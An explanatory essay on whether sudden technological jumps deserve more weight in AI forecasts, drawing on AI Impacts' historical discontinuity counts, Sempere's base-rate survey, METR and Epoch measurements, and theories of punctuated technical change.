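# Whether Sudden Technological Breakthroughs Deserve More Weight in Forecasting AI Progress

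## What a sudden breakthrough is and what it means to give it weight

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) usually begin with a record of past progress. A forecaster collects several years of test scores or some other measure, fits a line or curve to them, and extends it a few years ahead. This method assumes that the coming years will resemble the recorded ones. But technologies sometimes improve suddenly, so a forecaster can either rely on the extended trend alone or reserve some probability for a result far above it.

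Forecasters disagree about how much weight to give sudden breakthroughs. Some think trend-fitting neglects them almost by construction, since a line fitted to past data doesn't include events that haven't happened yet. Others reply that most celebrated breakthroughs turn out to be on trend when measured. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Paul Christiano have argued over the question for years, and AI Impacts, a research group that works on AI forecasting, has searched the history of technology for leaps to count. Part of the difficulty is that "sudden" can describe several quite different shapes on a graph.

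### Five patterns behind one word

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defines a discontinuity, or jump, as an advance that pushes some measure substantially above what past progress would lead one to expect. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual work. The group measures the size of a jump in years of progress, the number of years the baseline trend (the line or curve fitted to the earlier record) would have needed to produce the same gain. For example, it finds a jump of a bit over five years in 2007 on a rating list for chess programs.

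An invented series helps here. Suppose the best system scores 10 on some test in year one, 20 in year two and 30 in year three. The baseline trend is 10 points a year, and the next three years could go like this:

| What happens | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline trend continues | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| Jump | 70 | 80 | 90 |
| Slope change | 50 | 70 | 90 |
| Acceleration | 45 | 65 | 90 |
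| Threshold effect: test score | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| Threshold effect: a task that requires a score of 45 | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| Surprising steady growth: test score | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| Surprising steady growth: what observers expected | 30 | 30 | 30 |

In the jump, the score gains 40 points in a single year, then returns to its old pace of 10 points a year. This leaves it three years ahead of the old trend. In the slope change, the pace doubles to 20 points a year and stays there, without an initial jump in the score. Under acceleration, the yearly gain keeps growing, from 15 to 20 to 25 points.

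A jump, a slope change and an acceleration all reach 90 in year six, so someone who looks only then cannot tell which one happened. They differ in year four, when a reading of 70 against a forecast of 40 is hard to miss, while a reading of 45 could easily be noise.

Very fast acceleration can still feel like a jump to the people living through it. AI Impacts makes this point about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. The group does not count this as strictly a discontinuity, because each step would be only a little faster than the last, but it grants that a strong enough feedback loop would look much like one.

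The threshold effect needs two rows in the table because only one of them shows a sudden change. The system improves by 10 points a year, as before, but a task that was out of reach in year four becomes feasible in year five. Anybody who tracked only the task would report a breakthrough. When steady growth merely surprises people, the data show no sudden change at all. The observers are surprised because they assumed progress had stalled at 30, stopped checking, and next looked when the score was 60.

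All of this depends on the baseline, and AI Impacts admits to using judgment in choosing one. Suppose the record had been 10, 20, 40. A straight line through those points gives about 53 for year four, while a doubling curve gives 80. A score of 80 would then be nearly two years ahead of the straight line but exactly what the curve predicted. AI Impacts also excludes cases where a quantity first rises from zero, because even a trivial event, such as the first scooter of a new brand, would count as infinitely many years of progress.

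### Two yardsticks for AI

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines scores from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) on one scale, so that readers can compare models released years apart, even after a single test has hit its ceiling. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, reached 166. Newer models have since overtaken it.

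The time horizon comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that an AI agent is expected to complete at a stated success rate. It measures the difficulty of the task, not how long the agent runs. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. The newest frontier entry on METR's chart in August 2026 was an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with an 80% horizon of about 4 hours. When METR added that model on 8 May, it warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Measurement is still a problem in METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which describes the capabilities that matter for AI research as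 getting harder to measure.

The same progress can look steady or accelerating depending on how it is measured. Epoch AI finds that the top score on its index has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. Among the models METR has measured, a gain of about five index points went with a doubling of the 80% time horizon. Together, these figures imply that the horizon doubles roughly every four months. Linear growth on the index therefore corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon, which looks like acceleration when plotted in minutes on an ordinary axis, but neither plot shows a jump.

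The rate of AI progress does sometimes change. Epoch AI dates one change to April 2024, after which the best index score grew about 90% faster than before. Epoch calls this an acceleration, but it describes a shift from one steady rate to a higher one. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports a similar comparison of rates, METR's finding that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. Progress can speed up in this way without a sudden jump. In August 2025, the researcher who posts as ryan_greenblatt looked back on a year in which he had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress. He judged in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that progress had been somewhat faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps.

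The way progress is measured can also create an apparent leap. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recomputed METR's horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. Difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and those that take 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Because of this threshold effect in the measure, a modest improvement could multiply a model's horizon many times as it crossed the flat stretch. Current frontier models are well past that stretch, so the distortion mainly affects the earlier part of the chart.

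### Capability, use and output

Sudden change can occur in technical capability (what the best system does under test conditions), practical use (what people can rely on such systems for in their work) or economic output (what that use adds to production). These are only loosely linked, so a jump in one need not appear in the others.

A model that scores highly on capability may still not be ready to do a job. Epoch AI's staff have been giving models their own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and grading the results as they would a colleague's. In October 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. A later round included their successors. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met Epoch's standard for an employee,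 including the two at the top of the capabilities index.

Company data support the same conclusion but show more change. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the estimated success rate of its agents on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. That is a fast rise, and success varied widely by kind of work. Agents succeeded on their own 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. A single figure for "AI research ability" would hide most of this variation.

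In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam draws a harsher conclusion from such records. He calculates that AI reaches 80% success on real tasks that take about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The horizons estimated from the capabilities index are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. The direction of the gap is believable, but its size should be treated with some caution. Naam gets the longer horizons by converting index points, which extends METR's measurements beyond the range METR trusts. Task length is also measured differently. METR times skilled people who have little context for a task, and an expert who already knows the code may finish the same job up to ten times faster. Naam acknowledges this difference and fairly replies that a factor of ten does not explain a factor of 33.

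Economic output is a further step removed from benchmark scores. Hong and colleagues note that AI keeps saturating new benchmarks while its economic impact seems to grow more slowly. They attribute part of this gap to benchmark designers favouring tasks that are easy to grade and to developers sometimes training models to the test.

The use of AI can also change suddenly while its capability improves gradually. Suppose a firm's software reads invoices correctly 97% of the time, and its managers will stop having people double-check the results at 98%. A small upgrade could then end the double-checking within a month. This would be sudden for the clerks, but the gain in accuracy would fit the existing trend, and if invoices make up a hundredth of the firm's costs, its output would barely change. A question such as "will AI jump by 2028?" therefore can't be answered until someone specifies which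 quantity would jump.

### Three meanings of "more weight"

The phrase "more weight" is also ambiguous. In the invented test, where the trend forecast for year four is 40, a forecaster might give a 2% chance to a leap to 70.

She might raise that chance from 2% to 10%, so that she expects a leap in one such year out of ten rather than one in fifty. Her central forecast would hardly move, because 40 would still be by far the most likely result, and her average would rise only from 40.6 to 43. Weight in the proper sense is a probability like this, which can later be checked against the record.

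She might instead widen her range. Suppose she had put 80% of her probability between 36 and 44 and now spreads it between 30 and 50. This makes a breakthrough only slightly more likely in her forecast. If her uncertainty follows a bell curve, the wider range still leaves less than one chance in ten thousand of a score of 70 or more. To raise that chance to 2% just by widening the curve, she would need an 80% range from about 21 to 59, which would make the forecast nearly useless for ordinary years. A wider range also adds as much probability to disappointing results as to good ones. A forecaster can doubt the trend without believing in jumps, and vice versa.

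Or she might keep her estimate at 2% and prepare more. If an unforeseen leap would do 1,000 units of harm, and a precaution that itself does 5 units of harm would halve that, then at 2% the precaution prevents 10 units on average and is worth taking. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, takes roughly this position when he calls AI predictable in its median effects but subject to extreme risks in the tail, and recommends planning for both. This is sensible advice about preparation, and even someone who thinks jumps are very rare can accept it, but it isn't evidence that jumps are common. People who say that society should "take breakthroughs more seriously" often don't specify which of these things they want, so two of them can argue at length even though both put the probability at 2%.

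### Why the probability matters

The probability of a jump matters most directly because it affects how much warning people get. Suppose the invented test measures something dangerous, and regulators want safeguards in place before any system scores 65. On the baseline trend, they have until midway between years six and seven. Under the slope change, they have until some time in year five, and they can see an unusual reading of 50 in year four. After a jump, the first unusual reading is already 70. A jump also gives its developer a lead. A developer at 70 whose rivals follow the trend at 40 is three years ahead of them for as long as they cannot copy the advance. AI Impacts argues that two outcomes that worry many people in the field arguably require a large discontinuity: a single party gaining a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead that nobody else can contest, and a single moment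 of deployment that determines everything that follows. How much effort those outcomes deserve therefore depends on how likely a jump is. The likelihood also matters for plans that assume the trend will continue, such as a schedule of safety tests every six months or a retraining programme that assumes a decade of gradual change. Such plans are sound and inexpensive if jumps are rare enough, but otherwise they will fail in the year when people need them most.

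## Counting sudden jumps in past technologies

The frequency of sudden jumps in past technologies gives forecasters a base rate, a starting estimate of how likely a jump is before they look at any evidence about AI. A forecaster has reason to take the possibility seriously if one technology in three has at some point leapt a century ahead of its trend, but would want a strong argument for expecting AI to be an exception if only one in a thousand has. AI Impacts spent several years looking for this base rate in historical records of technologies as varied as explosives and bridges.

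### From old records to years of progress

The procedure in AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* starts with a suggestion that some technology improved suddenly, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793, a machine for pulling the seeds out of cotton. The researchers choose something to measure, which for a gin might be the pounds of cotton one worker can clean in a day, the cost of the cleaned cotton or the number of injuries. In practice the choice depended heavily on which data they could find. They record the best performance known at each date, using cautious figures when the sources are imprecise. If a source puts a machine's output between 10 and 12, they write down 10, and if they know only that an advance came between 2010 and 2015, they date it to 2015.

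Next they fit a baseline trend to estimate what someone who had seen only the earlier records would have expected of each new one. They assume a straight line or an exponential curve (growth by a constant percentage) unless the data very clearly follow some other shape, and they generally don't search for a curve that fits better. If progress has recently sped up, they may start a new trend from that point, but only after two surprising records in a row.

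The group gives an example of the arithmetic. Suppose the last record, set five years ago, was 600 units, and progress had been running at 2 units a year. A new machine now reaches 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old pace but took five, so the machine is 95 years early. AI Impacts would call this jump moderate, because it is worth between 10 and 100 years of progress; jumps worth 100 years or more are large. The result depends a little on whether the earlier trend is treated as linear or exponential. Growth of a third of a percent a year also adds 2 units a year at 600, but it compounds, so the machine would be only about 81 years early.

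Finally, a researcher judges by eye whether the jump is "robust", meaning that the earlier record was regular enough for the new point to fall clearly outside any plausible continuation of it. If a record is noisy and has one data point per century, a point a hundred years ahead of the best guess isn't very surprising, so the researcher marks it as not robust.

### The Great Eastern against two curves

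The choice of curve can matter far more than it does in that example. The steamship Great Eastern of 1858, which the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed, weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. AI Impacts had no long record of the world's largest ships, so it used the British Royal Navy's largest warships as a stand-in. This seems reasonable, because three years earlier the largest ship in the world had been only about 4% bigger than the navy's largest, and the overall trend therefore can't have been much steeper than the navy's. On an exponential baseline, the Great Eastern was about 400 years early, both in weight and in cargo capacity. (A fivefold gain takes that long at roughly 0.4% a year.)

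But the warships' percentage growth rate had been rising. Their size roughly followed a hyperbola, a curve that steepens until it reaches infinity at a definite date, in this case the late 1860s. Against that curve, the Great Eastern was only 11 or 13 years early, depending on the measure. Even an infinitely large ship couldn't have been much further ahead, because the curve reaches infinity within about that time. Using the hyperbola also eliminates the warships' own jumps of more than ten years, of which the usual baselines produce many.

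Neither answer is obviously right. The hyperbola fits the earlier warships better, and a forecaster who had drawn it in 1857 would have found the Great Eastern much less surprising. But she would also have expected arbitrarily large ships within a decade or so, and on many measures nobody built a larger one for about forty years. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, a short update on the search's findings, Grace (2020) admits to being unsure what to make of this. The ship was also a commercial failure. Its owners apparently never filled its holds, lost money for years and sold it in 1864 to a company that used it to lay telegraph cable.

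### Ten jumps of more than a century

AI Impacts (2015), last updated on 8 March 2021, covers 38 trends in around 21 areas of technology, although Grace's write-up says 37 at its start and 38 at its end. The researchers found 63 events that put at least one measure ten years or more ahead of its trend. Ten were large and robust, and five were moderate and robust. The other 48 departed from the best-guess trend, often by more than a century, but the earlier record was too irregular for this to mean much.

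| Event | Year | What it improved | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | height of structures | over 1,000 |
| SS Great Eastern | 1858 | size of ships | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | altitude reached | 227 |
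| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | length of bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | explosive power by weight | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile | 1957 | speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| YBa2Cu3O7 | 1987 | temperature of superconduction | 140 |

AI Impacts' *Cases of Discontinuous Technological Progress* (2014) lists the five moderate events as the warship HMS Warrior (1860), the Eiffel Tower (1889), the Fairey Delta 2 aircraft (1956), pellets shot into space (1957) and the Burj Khalifa skyscraper (2009).

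Nuclear weapons are the largest jump in the table. Chemical explosives took about a thousand years to go from half the power of TNT to twice its power, weight for weight, and the bombs of 1945 were around 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. At the earlier rate of two doublings per thousand years, the eleven or so further doublings needed to reach that level would have taken roughly 5,600 years. AI Impacts estimates about 7,000. A straight line through the same two figures would give three million years, so the exponential curve gives a more cautious estimate of the jump.

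Grace suggests that several features of nuclear weapons could explain the jump. Physicists had only recently discovered fission, which releases far more energy per kilogram than any chemical reaction. By the time they understood that a bomb was possible, it was already worth a huge effort, and the Manhattan Project spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. A bomb also needs a critical mass of material to sustain a chain reaction. However, AI Impacts found no clear evidence that the first nuclear weapons gave more explosive power per dollar than ordinary explosives, although its cost estimates are very uncertain.

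Superconductors show both a sudden jump and a lasting change in the rate of progress. A superconductor carries electricity without resistance once it is cold enough. Mercury, the first one discovered, in 1911, has to be colder than 4.2 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero). Over the following decades, the highest known superconducting temperature rose by about 0.41 kelvin a year. Physicists took the theory that explained the effect, published in 1957, to rule out superconduction above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 two researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at around that temperature. Grace thinks this was surprising mostly for theoretical reasons, since it put the record only 26 years ahead of an uneven trend. The larger jump came a year later, when a related ceramic, YBa2Cu3O7, superconducted at over 90 kelvin. At the old pace, a gain of about 60 kelvin would have taken nearly 150 years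 (AI Impacts' exact figure is 140). From then on the record rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, about fourteen times as fast as before.

The flight of 1919 looks like a threshold effect. Aeroplanes had been getting faster and flying further every year, but they couldn't set a speed record for crossing the Atlantic non-stop until they could fly about 1,600 miles. When the British pilots Alcock and Brown made the crossing in a modified bomber, they averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. The jump was so large because the record reflected sixteen years of gains in aeroplane speed at once. Grace estimates that the Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 would have been only about six years ahead of the ships if it had had the range. The missile of 1957 was a more extreme case. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it can cross an ocean only if it is travelling at thousands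 of miles an hour when it starts to coast. Anybody who had tracked rockets separately from aeroplanes could plausibly have predicted that jump, so a leap in one measure need not surprise a well-informed forecaster.

### What the jumps had in common

Grace looked for patterns across all 63 events, including the unclear ones, and the most useful for a forecaster links jumps to changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends changed pace sharply at least once, and in fourteen of those, at least one of the changes coincided with a jump. If this holds up, a forecaster who sees a jump should expect faster progress afterwards rather than a return to the old rate. Grace calls the pattern a quick observation that somebody should check before relying on it.

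The pace of progress can also change greatly without any clear jump. The intensity of the brightest artificial light grew by around half a percent a year until roughly the 1940s and then by an average of 90% a year for 65 years, yet AI Impacts found no robust jump in it. The yearly increase in the land speed record went from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour around the arrival of jet-propelled cars, but no record came ten years early when measured against the whole history of records. In both cases, a forecaster who considered only jumps would have missed the main change, which was the faster pace.

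Jumps were also much more common in measures of a product's features than in measures of its performance. AI Impacts defines features as qualities that are desirable but aren't the main point of the product, such as the size of a ship. Performance measures are closer to the main point, such as the amount of cotton a worker can clean per day with a cotton gin. The researchers found 32 jumps of more than a century in 16 trends about features, and none in six trends about performance. A plausible reason is that people already push hard on the things they care about most, while a feature can stay far below what is possible until somebody has a reason to want more of it. The Paris Gun, a German weapon of the First World War, threw shells about 25 miles into the air when the previous known record was around one mile. It was inaccurate, carried a small payload and wore out its barrels, and Grace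 suspects that such a gun had been feasible for some time but not worth building. However, six trends are a small sample, and features may be easier to measure.

Some of the concentration comes from the choice of subjects. Four of the ten large events improved the speed of crossing the Atlantic, which the group had measured in three ways. Most jumps happened after 1800, but better records could explain that, and there is no sign of a steady increase since. Seven of the nine robust events after 1900, counting both large and moderate ones, happened by 1960. The study included two AI measures, chess ratings and image recognition, and neither contained a jump equal to ten years of progress.

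### Cases that people suggested because they looked sudden

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contained at least one large, robust jump. This share can't be generalized to all technologies, because AI Impacts deliberately looked for jumps. It collected around ninety suggestions by asking people for technologies that had improved abruptly, and its researchers also searched Google Images for graphs with a sharp rise. It also paid a bounty for strong historical examples, between $50 and $500 each according to Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*.

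An invented example shows how much this could distort the result. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 technologies have made a large jump. People remember the dramatic ones, so they suggest 12 of those 20, and 26 others that only seemed sudden. A researcher who measures all 38 will find large jumps in 32% of them, although the true share is 2%. Nobody knows how strong the effect was in the real study, but AI Impacts says its cases are probably "heavily skewed" towards jumps and offers its own 32% as a loose upper bound.

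Grace nonetheless came to think that jumps were more common than she had believed. She had taken the difficulty of finding good examples as evidence that few existed. Later the team received better suggestions and found many jumps where it hadn't been looking, which suggested that its earlier searches had not been very effective.

### Sempere's survey of fifty technologies

In *a prior for technological discontinuities*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors presumably weren't thinking about jumps when they compiled it. After reading about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, he judged that 19 had made a jump, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't. He rated 12 of the jumps as "big": aviation, nuclear weapons, petroleum, printing, spaceflight, rockets, aluminium, radar, radio, the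 automobile, the transistor and the polymerase chain reaction (a method of copying DNA).

That is 24%, but by a much looser standard than AI Impacts used. Sempere borrowed the 32% from AI Impacts and assumed that about a third of his big cases would hold up under a more thorough investigation, which left 4 technologies in 50. He thinks this may exclude too many. For example, AI Impacts doesn't count the fall in book prices after the European printing press as a large, robust jump, and he suspects that the "robust" test often excludes real jumps because the data are poor.

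His notes on each technology, which he published in October 2020 as *Added techprior database*, suggest that his count should be discounted somewhat. For aluminium, he points to new refining processes that made the metal cheap, which could well be a jump in price. For petroleum, he writes only that it "took off" from about 1850, which could equally describe a change in slope. He lists the transistor as a "maybe" but still counts it among the twelve. He also warns that people with an interest in jumps, including himself, may see too many of them, and suggests pooling several people's assessments.

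One commenter objected to the whole exercise, arguing that with enough hindsight and archival work, a researcher can make anything look continuous, even the Industrial Revolution, by finding a few specialists who had watched some number rise gradually. The commenter thought it would be better to ask whether a change was sudden for other large groups and the way they made decisions, as European ships were for the Aztecs. Sempere replied that he hadn't done this. He counted radar as a sudden jump because it improved so quickly, even though it went through several versions during the Second World War, each better than the last. He also noted that German submarines became far less effective once the Allies had radar. If he had been too ready to see continuity, he added, then 12 in 50 would be a lower bound.

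A commenter who had worked on the AI Impacts study questioned the discount because the 32% was the share of promising, well-documented candidates that passed the final tests, whereas Sempere had applied it to technologies that had passed only a quick reading. This made 4 in 50 seem too high. The overlap between the two lists suggested otherwise, since AI Impacts had investigated eight of Sempere's technologies and found large, robust jumps in three, which is slightly more than 32%. The commenter still worried that entries such as "robotics" cover many separate technologies, so a jump in one of them is weak evidence of how often a single technology jumps.

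Sempere answered that eight cases are too few to draw a conclusion from, because at a true rate of 32%, two and three successes are almost equally likely (28% and 27%). He then split his 50 entries into broad and narrow and found big jumps in 24% of each. By his judgments, breadth seems to matter little for big jumps, though medium jumps were nearly three times as common among the broad entries.

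Sempere had mentioned GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, as a possible jump. A commenter replied that OpenAI had spent more to move further along a known curve, so any jump was in investment. Someone else answered that several of AI Impacts' historical jumps had also come from sudden investment. Both points seem correct. Forecasters have some warning if they can see the spending coming, but not if a government runs a secret project, as the United States did in the 1940s.

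### Jumps that the records can hide

The selection of cases inflates the count, but other features of the method could make it too low. Early records are often so thin that AI Impacts can't tell a leap from a gap in the data. Two little-known cotton gins, from 1747 and 1788, each appear to be more than a thousand years ahead of the trend, while Whitney's famous one is only 10 to 25 years ahead. The researchers suspect that they are missing the small steps in between, so they don't count any of the three as robust. They may be right, but a real jump in the eighteenth century would look much the same. Their figures for book production are also sparse, at intervals of fifty or a hundred years. They show production doubling every 43 years after the printing press instead of every 104, but are too far apart to show how suddenly the change began.

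The choice of measure can also hide a jump. AI Impacts looked for one in the treatment of syphilis because penicillin is known as a breakthrough. It found none in American cases or deaths, and deaths fell fastest slightly before penicillin could have been in wide use. Penicillin doesn't appear to have been much more effective than its predecessor for patients who completed the treatment. But it was far less unpleasant to take, so the natural place to look for a jump would be the total burden of treatment, including side effects, for which there are no ready figures. Grace's rough impression is that this burden had already been falling quickly, since the previous drug had itself replaced mercury.

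Freedom to choose the measure can also create a jump. The first transatlantic telegraph counts as a 2,085-year jump because the measure chosen was the time to send a 140-character message. The cable took 16 hours to carry 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. The cable also failed after about a month.

AI Impacts also subtracts waiting time when it measures a jump. If a technology stands still for a century and then makes a century's worth of progress at once, AI Impacts counts no jump, because the new record matches the long-run average rate of progress. This is a fair way to measure surprise against a long trend. But some technologies may progress mainly in short bursts separated by long lulls, and for them the method will record much less suddenness than people experienced at the time. Finding out whether such technologies are common would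 require larger datasets of technical records than AI Impacts had.

### From a count to a yearly rate

A forecaster usually wants the chance of a jump within some number of years, which figures like "a third of trends" or "4 in 50" don't give. She can estimate it by dividing the number of jumps by the number of technology-years, the total years of record across all the technologies. Nine of AI Impacts' ten large events happened after 1800. If its 38 trends each had 200 years of usable records since then, they would total 7,600 technology-years, and the rate would be about 0.12% a year. Many records are shorter (the chess ratings begin in 1984), and an average of 100 years would double the rate to 0.24%. Counting only the years since 1960 leaves one large event, the superconductor, and a rate of about 0.04%, though a single event is a poor basis for any rate.

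AI Impacts reports rates that differ by a factor of five. Grace gives an average of 0.1% a year for large, robust jumps, while the project page, AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), also has a figure of about 0.02% for all years of all measures together. The figures differ mainly because the researchers averaged in different ways. If one trend has a single jump in 100 years and another has none in 9,900, together they have one jump in 10,000 years, or 0.01% a year. But the first trend's rate is 1% and the second's is zero, so the average of the two rates is 0.5%, fifty times as much. Adding up all the years gives most of the influence to very long records, such as the heights of ancient structures, where the early data are worst, while averaging the rates gives a short record as much influence as a long one.

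Among Sempere's technologies with a big jump, the average time from first mention to jump was 1,055 years, which again suggests a chance of about 0.1% a year. He thought this misleading, since people had known of printing and aluminium in some form for millennia. When he left out printing and counted from 1750, or from the technology's beginning if that came later, the average wait fell to 88 years, or about 1% a year. This rate applies only to technologies that jump at some point. He expected roughly 10% of technologies to make a large, robust jump, so he multiplied the two figures and got 0.1% a year again.

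The last step leaves out the years recorded for technologies that never jumped. His eleven waits add up to 969 years. If the other 38 technologies (again excluding printing) averaged 200 years each, the total would be about 8,600 technology-years, and eleven big jumps in that time would be a rate of 0.13% a year. If only a third of those jumps would pass the stricter test, the rate falls to about 0.04%.

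| Basis of the estimate | Chance per year | Chance in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, all years added together | 0.02% | 0.2% |
| Sempere, strict jumps, with the years of technologies that never jumped | 0.04% | 0.4% |
| AI Impacts, average of the trends' own rates | 0.1% | 1% |
| Sempere, 10% of technologies at 1% a year | 0.1% | 1% |
| Nine events since 1800, 200 years per trend | 0.12% | 1.2% |
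| Nine events since 1800, 100 years per trend | 0.24% | 2.3% |
| Sempere, a technology certain to jump at some point | 1% | 10% |

The last column assumes that the chance of a jump is the same every year, which is doubtful. Sempere's waits range from 13 to 163 years, and he notes that a technology might have to mature before it can jump. Still, apart from the last row, which assumes that a jump is coming, the estimates all lie between about one in 500 and one in 40 per decade. AI Impacts can therefore call the base rate "extremely low" even though a third of its trends contain a large jump, because most of those trends are long.

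These rates apply to one measure at a time. If a forecaster follows 20 measures in a field, each with a 0.1% chance of jumping per year, the chance that at least one will jump within a decade is about 18%, provided they move independently. The chance for any particular measure is only about 1%.

A more awkward problem is that AI Impacts measures jumps in years of progress at the previous rate, so a jump of a given number of years is a much larger improvement in a fast technology than in a slow one. On the exponential baseline used for the Great Eastern, ship size grew 0.4% a year, so a ship 4% larger than expected would be ten years early. In a technology that doubles every year, a ten-year jump would be a thousandfold improvement. The time horizon of AI systems has lately doubled about every four months, so a ten-year jump would multiply it by about a billion. A jump of one or two years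 could matter a great deal for AI, but the historical count gives no frequency for jumps of that size because AI Impacts only counted those of at least ten years.

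## Theories of sudden and gradual technical change, tested on large datasets

AI Impacts' counts don't explain why a technology might stand still for decades and then improve all at once. Since the 1980s, historians and management scholars have offered theories of punctuated change, in which long periods of little improvement end in short bursts that bring most of the gain. Researchers have recently tested the general idea on millions of records.

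Sood, James and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, write that earlier research had not settled whether technologies progress in sudden bursts. Some scholars doubt that they do. The historian George Basalla, for example, saw invention as an accumulation of many minor improvements rather than the work of a few geniuses. Those who expect bursts disagree about the cause, which could be a new idea, a contest between rival designs or the use of an old technology in a new market. Each cause would give a forecaster different signs to watch for.

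### New ideas and their refinement

In *The Lever of Riches* (1990), the economic historian Joel Mokyr distinguished macroinventions, which are radical new ideas that create a kind of technology without clear precedent, from microinventions, which are small improvements to existing technology. A macroinvention arrives suddenly, but its performance and cost then improve gradually through microinventions, which account for most of the gain. The first steam engines wasted nearly all of their fuel, and engineers spent more than a century making them efficient. A graph of performance may therefore show nothing remarkable in the year of a macroinvention.

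Mokyr also argues that even a cluster of such inventions doesn't guarantee lasting growth. He finds it easy to imagine Western economies adopting the techniques of 1750 to 1800, including new spinning machines, coke smelting and stationary steam engines, but developing them little further. Cotton would have replaced wool, inefficient steam engines would have replaced muscle power, and wrought iron would have become plentiful. Progress would then have levelled off, so a graph of it would show a jump but no lasting change in slope. Mokyr compares this scenario to the wave of inventions in the fifteenth century.

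Forecasters have almost nothing to measure before a macroinvention, because the technology does not exist yet. Once it does, they can track how it is refined. If refinements keep coming from many sources, the invention is likely to change the pace of progress for a long time. If nobody improves it, it has probably already made most of its contribution.

### Rival designs and the standard that follows

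Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson, who study organisations, looked for breaks in the technical records of whole industries. In 1986 they sorted these breaks by their effect on established firms. A competence-enhancing break builds on what the firms already know, while a competence-destroying one requires skills they don't have. They tested the theory on airlines, cement makers and minicomputer makers, and the results supported their basic hypotheses. AcaWiki's *Technological discontinuities and organizational environments* notes that the test was somewhat limited because the airlines had no competence-destroying break to study.

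In *Technological Discontinuities and Dominant Designs* (1990), the same two researchers described a cycle. A breakthrough starts an "era of ferment", in which firms try many competing versions of the new technology. Eventually the industry settles on a single dominant design and makes small improvements to it until the next breakthrough.

Anderson and Tushman traced this cycle through about 90 years of cement and glass making and 24 years of minicomputers. A single standard generally emerged where patents were not a significant factor. The original breakthrough never became the standard, which was always somewhat behind the best the industry could build. Most of the technical progress they observed came in the eras of ferment.

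On this theory, the breakthrough is sudden, progress during the ferment is fast but spread over a period, and progress after the ferment is gradual. A forecaster can recognize a ferment while it is happening by the number of incompatible designs on sale and the number of new firms entering the industry, but she can't use these signs to predict when the next one will begin. Sales are a late signal, because in all three industries they peaked only after a dominant design had emerged.

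### Old technologies in new uses

Daniel Levinthal, another management scholar, argues that the sudden event is a change of use. *The Slow Pace of Rapid Technological Change* (Levinthal, 1998) borrows the idea of speciation from evolutionary biology, where a population that moves into a new habitat can become a new species. The equivalent in technology is applying an existing technology to a new purpose. The technology barely changes at that moment, but its new users judge it by different criteria and may have far more money to spend, so developers now improve it in a different direction and often much faster. The resulting version may then spread to other markets and drive out the technologies already there.

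Levinthal applies this to the history of wireless communication, beginning with Heinrich Hertz's experiments. The value of early wireless depended on the setting. A transmitter with a range of a few miles was a poor substitute for a telegraph wire on land, but ships at sea couldn't use a wire. Someone who followed only the land market would have missed years of steady improvement and then seen a new competitor appear suddenly. The transatlantic flight of 1919 was a similar case.

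This theory is the most encouraging for a forecaster, because she can measure the technology before the burst. She would look for a technology that is improving steadily in a small market and estimate when it will be good enough for a larger one. She would still have to guess which market it will enter, and there are many possible uses.

The use of a technology can also change abruptly without any change of market. In *A Punctuated-Equilibrium Model of Technology Diffusion* (Loch and Huberman, 1999), an old and a new technology both improve in small steps, and people choose repeatedly between them. Each technology is worth more to its users when others use it too, so there are two stable states, with nearly everyone using either the old technology or the new one.

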